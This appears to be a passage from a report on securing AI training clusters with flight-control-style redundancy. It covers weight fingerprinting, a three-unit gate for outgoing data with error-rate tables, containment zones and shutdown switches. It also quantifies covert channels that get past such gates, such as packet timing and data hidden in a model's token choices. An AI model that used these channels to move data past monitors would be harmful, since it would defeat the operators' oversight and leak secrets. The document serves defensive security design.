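Each unit checks a saved copy of the model by calculating a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. The calculation uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding, and three different processors get identical results. In this respect the job is easier than flight control. A unit that reads one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to check a one-terabyte model, and training can continue in the meantime.

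A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the copy since the units recorded the fingerprint. The weights could already have been wrong, so the operator would still need to recheck a sample of the training work.

Start-up checks work in a similar way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accelerators run only firmware (a chip's built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. The standard is an early draft meant to protect AI models against the most capable governments. Because the accelerator does the checking, a dishonest manufacturer could get malicious firmware through the check. Separate controllers from other makers could compare the firmware with an approved fingerprint before loading it, though they would not detect a trojan in the accelerator's circuits.

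Power control may not need three units. Lala and Harper explain that a jet engine's controller typically has two computers, and the engine shuts down if one fails, which is acceptable because the airplane has another engine. An operator could likewise give a rack of accelerators two power controllers and shut the rack down if one fails.

### A gate for outgoing data

Suppose an operator allows only a few kinds of file to leave a cluster, such as progress reports in a fixed format, and keeps a list of permitted sizes and destinations. Three units check each file against the list. One might be an FPGA, and the other two might use processors from different makers. A separate team programs each unit.

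The three units are connected in a row. The first checks the file and passes it to the second, which checks it again and passes it to the third, the only unit connected to the outside. The file leaves only if all three approve it, so the gate needs no voter. As with two layers of encryption, one sabotaged unit is not enough to leak a secret file. A sabotaged first unit receives every file, but anything it sends must pass the other two. A sabotaged third unit receives only files that the first two have approved.

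The operator could instead release a file when any two units approve it. That requires a separate voting circuit, which would need as much protection as the units.

Assume that each unit independently approves a forbidden file 1% of the time and blocks a valid one 1% of the time. If all three must approve:

- forbidden file released = 0.01³ = one in a million
- valid file blocked = 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

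If two approvals are enough, the chance of either mistake is 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%.

With 1,000 valid files a day, the unanimous gate would wrongly block about 30, which staff could review by hand, and the two-of-three gate would block about one every three days. If something in the cluster also tried to send 1,000 forbidden files a day, the two-of-three gate would release about one every three days, and the unanimous gate one in almost three years. Unanimity is the better rule for secrets because a blocked file can be sent later, but nobody can recall a leaked one. A sensible operator would also close the gate after a burst of refusals.

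If a sabotaged unit approves everything, the unanimous gate releases 0.01% of forbidden files and the two-of-three gate releases about 2%. If the unit blocks everything, the unanimous gate releases no files, while the two-of-three gate blocks about 2% of valid files.

Shared faults do the most damage to the unanimous gate's main advantage. The table applies the beta-factor model to both kinds of mistake.

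| Share of each unit's mistakes that all three make together | Forbidden file released, all must approve | Valid file blocked, all must approve | Either mistake, two must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.010% | 2.95% | 0.039% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the units share 1% of their mistakes, the unanimous gate releases about 100 times as many forbidden files as it would if their mistakes were independent. If they share 10%, it is hardly better than a two-of-three gate at stopping leaks, yet it blocks more than 20 times as many valid files. Requiring unanimity is therefore worth the extra blocked files only if the units are very different.

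An error in the list of rules would affect all three units, whatever hardware they use. All three would also approve a report that obeys every rule but has a secret hidden inside it.

### What a gate can miss

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published design to this gate. The device would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world, so that one country could check another's compliance with an AI treaty. It records fingerprints of the traffic for later audit and does not judge each message. It also overwrites parts of messages that could carry hidden signals and releases data on a fixed schedule.

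The device doesn't need a processor that both countries trust. Each country supplies some of the parts, and optical splitters give each country a copy of the light signals so it can check the other's equipment. The countries' opposing interests are probably a better reason to expect independence than having two suppliers that might use the same foundry.

The device would still leave several ways to leak data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100-gigabit link where the device holds data for 10 milliseconds before releasing it. A dishonest cluster could signal about 19 bits per interval by varying how many packets it sends. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 130 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take about 0.14 seconds. Limiting a leak's speed therefore protects weights much better than keys, which should stay in separate hardware.

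The order of the packets could carry much more information. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing the number of packets on each connection and the order in which connections take turns, which would leave only small signals such as when a connection opens or closes. The cluster could also fake breakdowns at chosen moments, but they estimate this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

The largest leak is through the model's own answers. An AI model often has several reasonable choices for its next word, and a dishonest operator could hide data in those choices. Auditors can rerun the model to check for this, but they must tolerate small differences between runs, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case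 is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes full use of the cluster and complete control of its answers.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data, which would limit a leak even if nobody recognized it. A 100-gigabit link could carry a one-terabyte model out in 80 seconds, while a one-megabit link would need about three months. The one-megabit figure is illustrative, and they suggest setting the limit according to the model's size and the threat. A cap works only if the cluster's legitimate output is much smaller than the model, which may not be true of a cluster that serves many customers.

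### Containment zones

Flight-control engineers divide a system into parts so that a failure in one cannot spread to the others, as Boeing did by letting each flight computer transmit on only one bus. In a training cluster, all-reduce can spread one chip's errors to the others because it combines values from all participating chips and sends each the result.

An operator could put a boundary between groups of accelerators and check the gradients that cross it. Suppose a cluster has 16 groups, and one sends a gradient 1,000 times too large. Averaging it with the others would make the result about 63 times too large. A small controller could compare the sizes of the 16 gradients and discard the bad one, losing only a sixteenth of that step's data. It would miss a 1% error, because healthy groups process different data and their gradients never match exactly. It would also miss a trojan that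 enlarged every group's gradient equally.

Boundaries are easier to build around whole servers than around single chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests taps that record random samples of traffic, but concludes that tapping the links between a chip and its memory or neighboring chips would be very difficult. Taps farther out are more practical but reveal less. Boundaries could also be built into network cards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that these are typically simpler than a server's main processor and already handle data passing between servers. Amazon's Nitro system uses them to separate customers who share a machine.

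Thiergart and colleagues use containment to protect secrets. Their "Weight Enclaves" are isolated zones, each within a single building, that hold the model weights and run only approved code. Staff would have to use encrypted disks to move out anything larger than the outgoing cap allows. This would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because a full gradient has one number for each weight and can be as large as the model. The draft lists this problem as an open question and suggests, speculatively, that some kinds of training could exchange gradients by disk once a day.

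### A fallback that does not need the suspect chips

Pilots can put the 777 into direct mode and fly without the flight computers. A cluster's equivalent could be a switch that cuts the outgoing link, another that cuts the power, and a verified offline copy of the model. The switches should not rely on the accelerators or the cluster management software, since either might be at fault.

A cluster has an advantage over an aircraft in flight because it can stop. Bartley explains that if both actuators on one of the 777's elevators fail, they lock the elevator in place, and the crew has to keep flying with the remaining controls. An operator who distrusts a cluster can turn it off, return to an earlier copy of the model and lose only time and money. Any accelerators from a second maker that the operator keeps for rechecking could run small jobs in the meantime.

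The cost of lost computing time could still make people hesitate to shut down a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that this cost complicates decisions about containing an attack. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping 100,000 accelerators costs $200,000 an hour. An operator would do better to agree on the conditions for a shutdown in advance than to argue about them during an incident.

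### What has been built

Most of the published designs for AI data centers have not been built. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software at about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second it would need, but other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that faster speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

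The closest working equipment is the military's cross domain solutions, which are gates that filter data passing between networks with different levels of secrecy. Adam (2024), in the Pentagon presentation *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, says that a new one takes at least two to five years to develop, costs millions of dollars, and must pass government laboratory tests. That is far more than the estimate for a demonstration but small next to the cost of a large cluster. Adam also lists the gates as high-value targets, including for attacks through their supply chains. They need regular patches, and hardware versions can be much cheaper to maintain on weapon systems.

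Using different suppliers also adds complexity and can lead to mistakes, according to the federal security standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on. They still require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, but they do not ask for different suppliers inside the accelerator's own security system. *C8s* (2026), which describes a way to run programs on servers whose operators the user does not trust, also requires trust in a single hardware manufacturer and assumes that nobody physically attacks the chips.

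Small units, such as those that check keys or short files, could use chips that are too slow for AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites open-source processors such as OpenTitan as a precedent for hardware that both rivals could trust, but notes that they perform far worse than AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the Trusted Foundry program could make some components if the government cooperated.

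Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief have taken part in this work. Thiergart and colleagues thank them both, but note that the people they list do not necessarily endorse the draft. The task force behind the draft aims to let AI companies reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a first draft that identifies gaps and gives basic recommendations.
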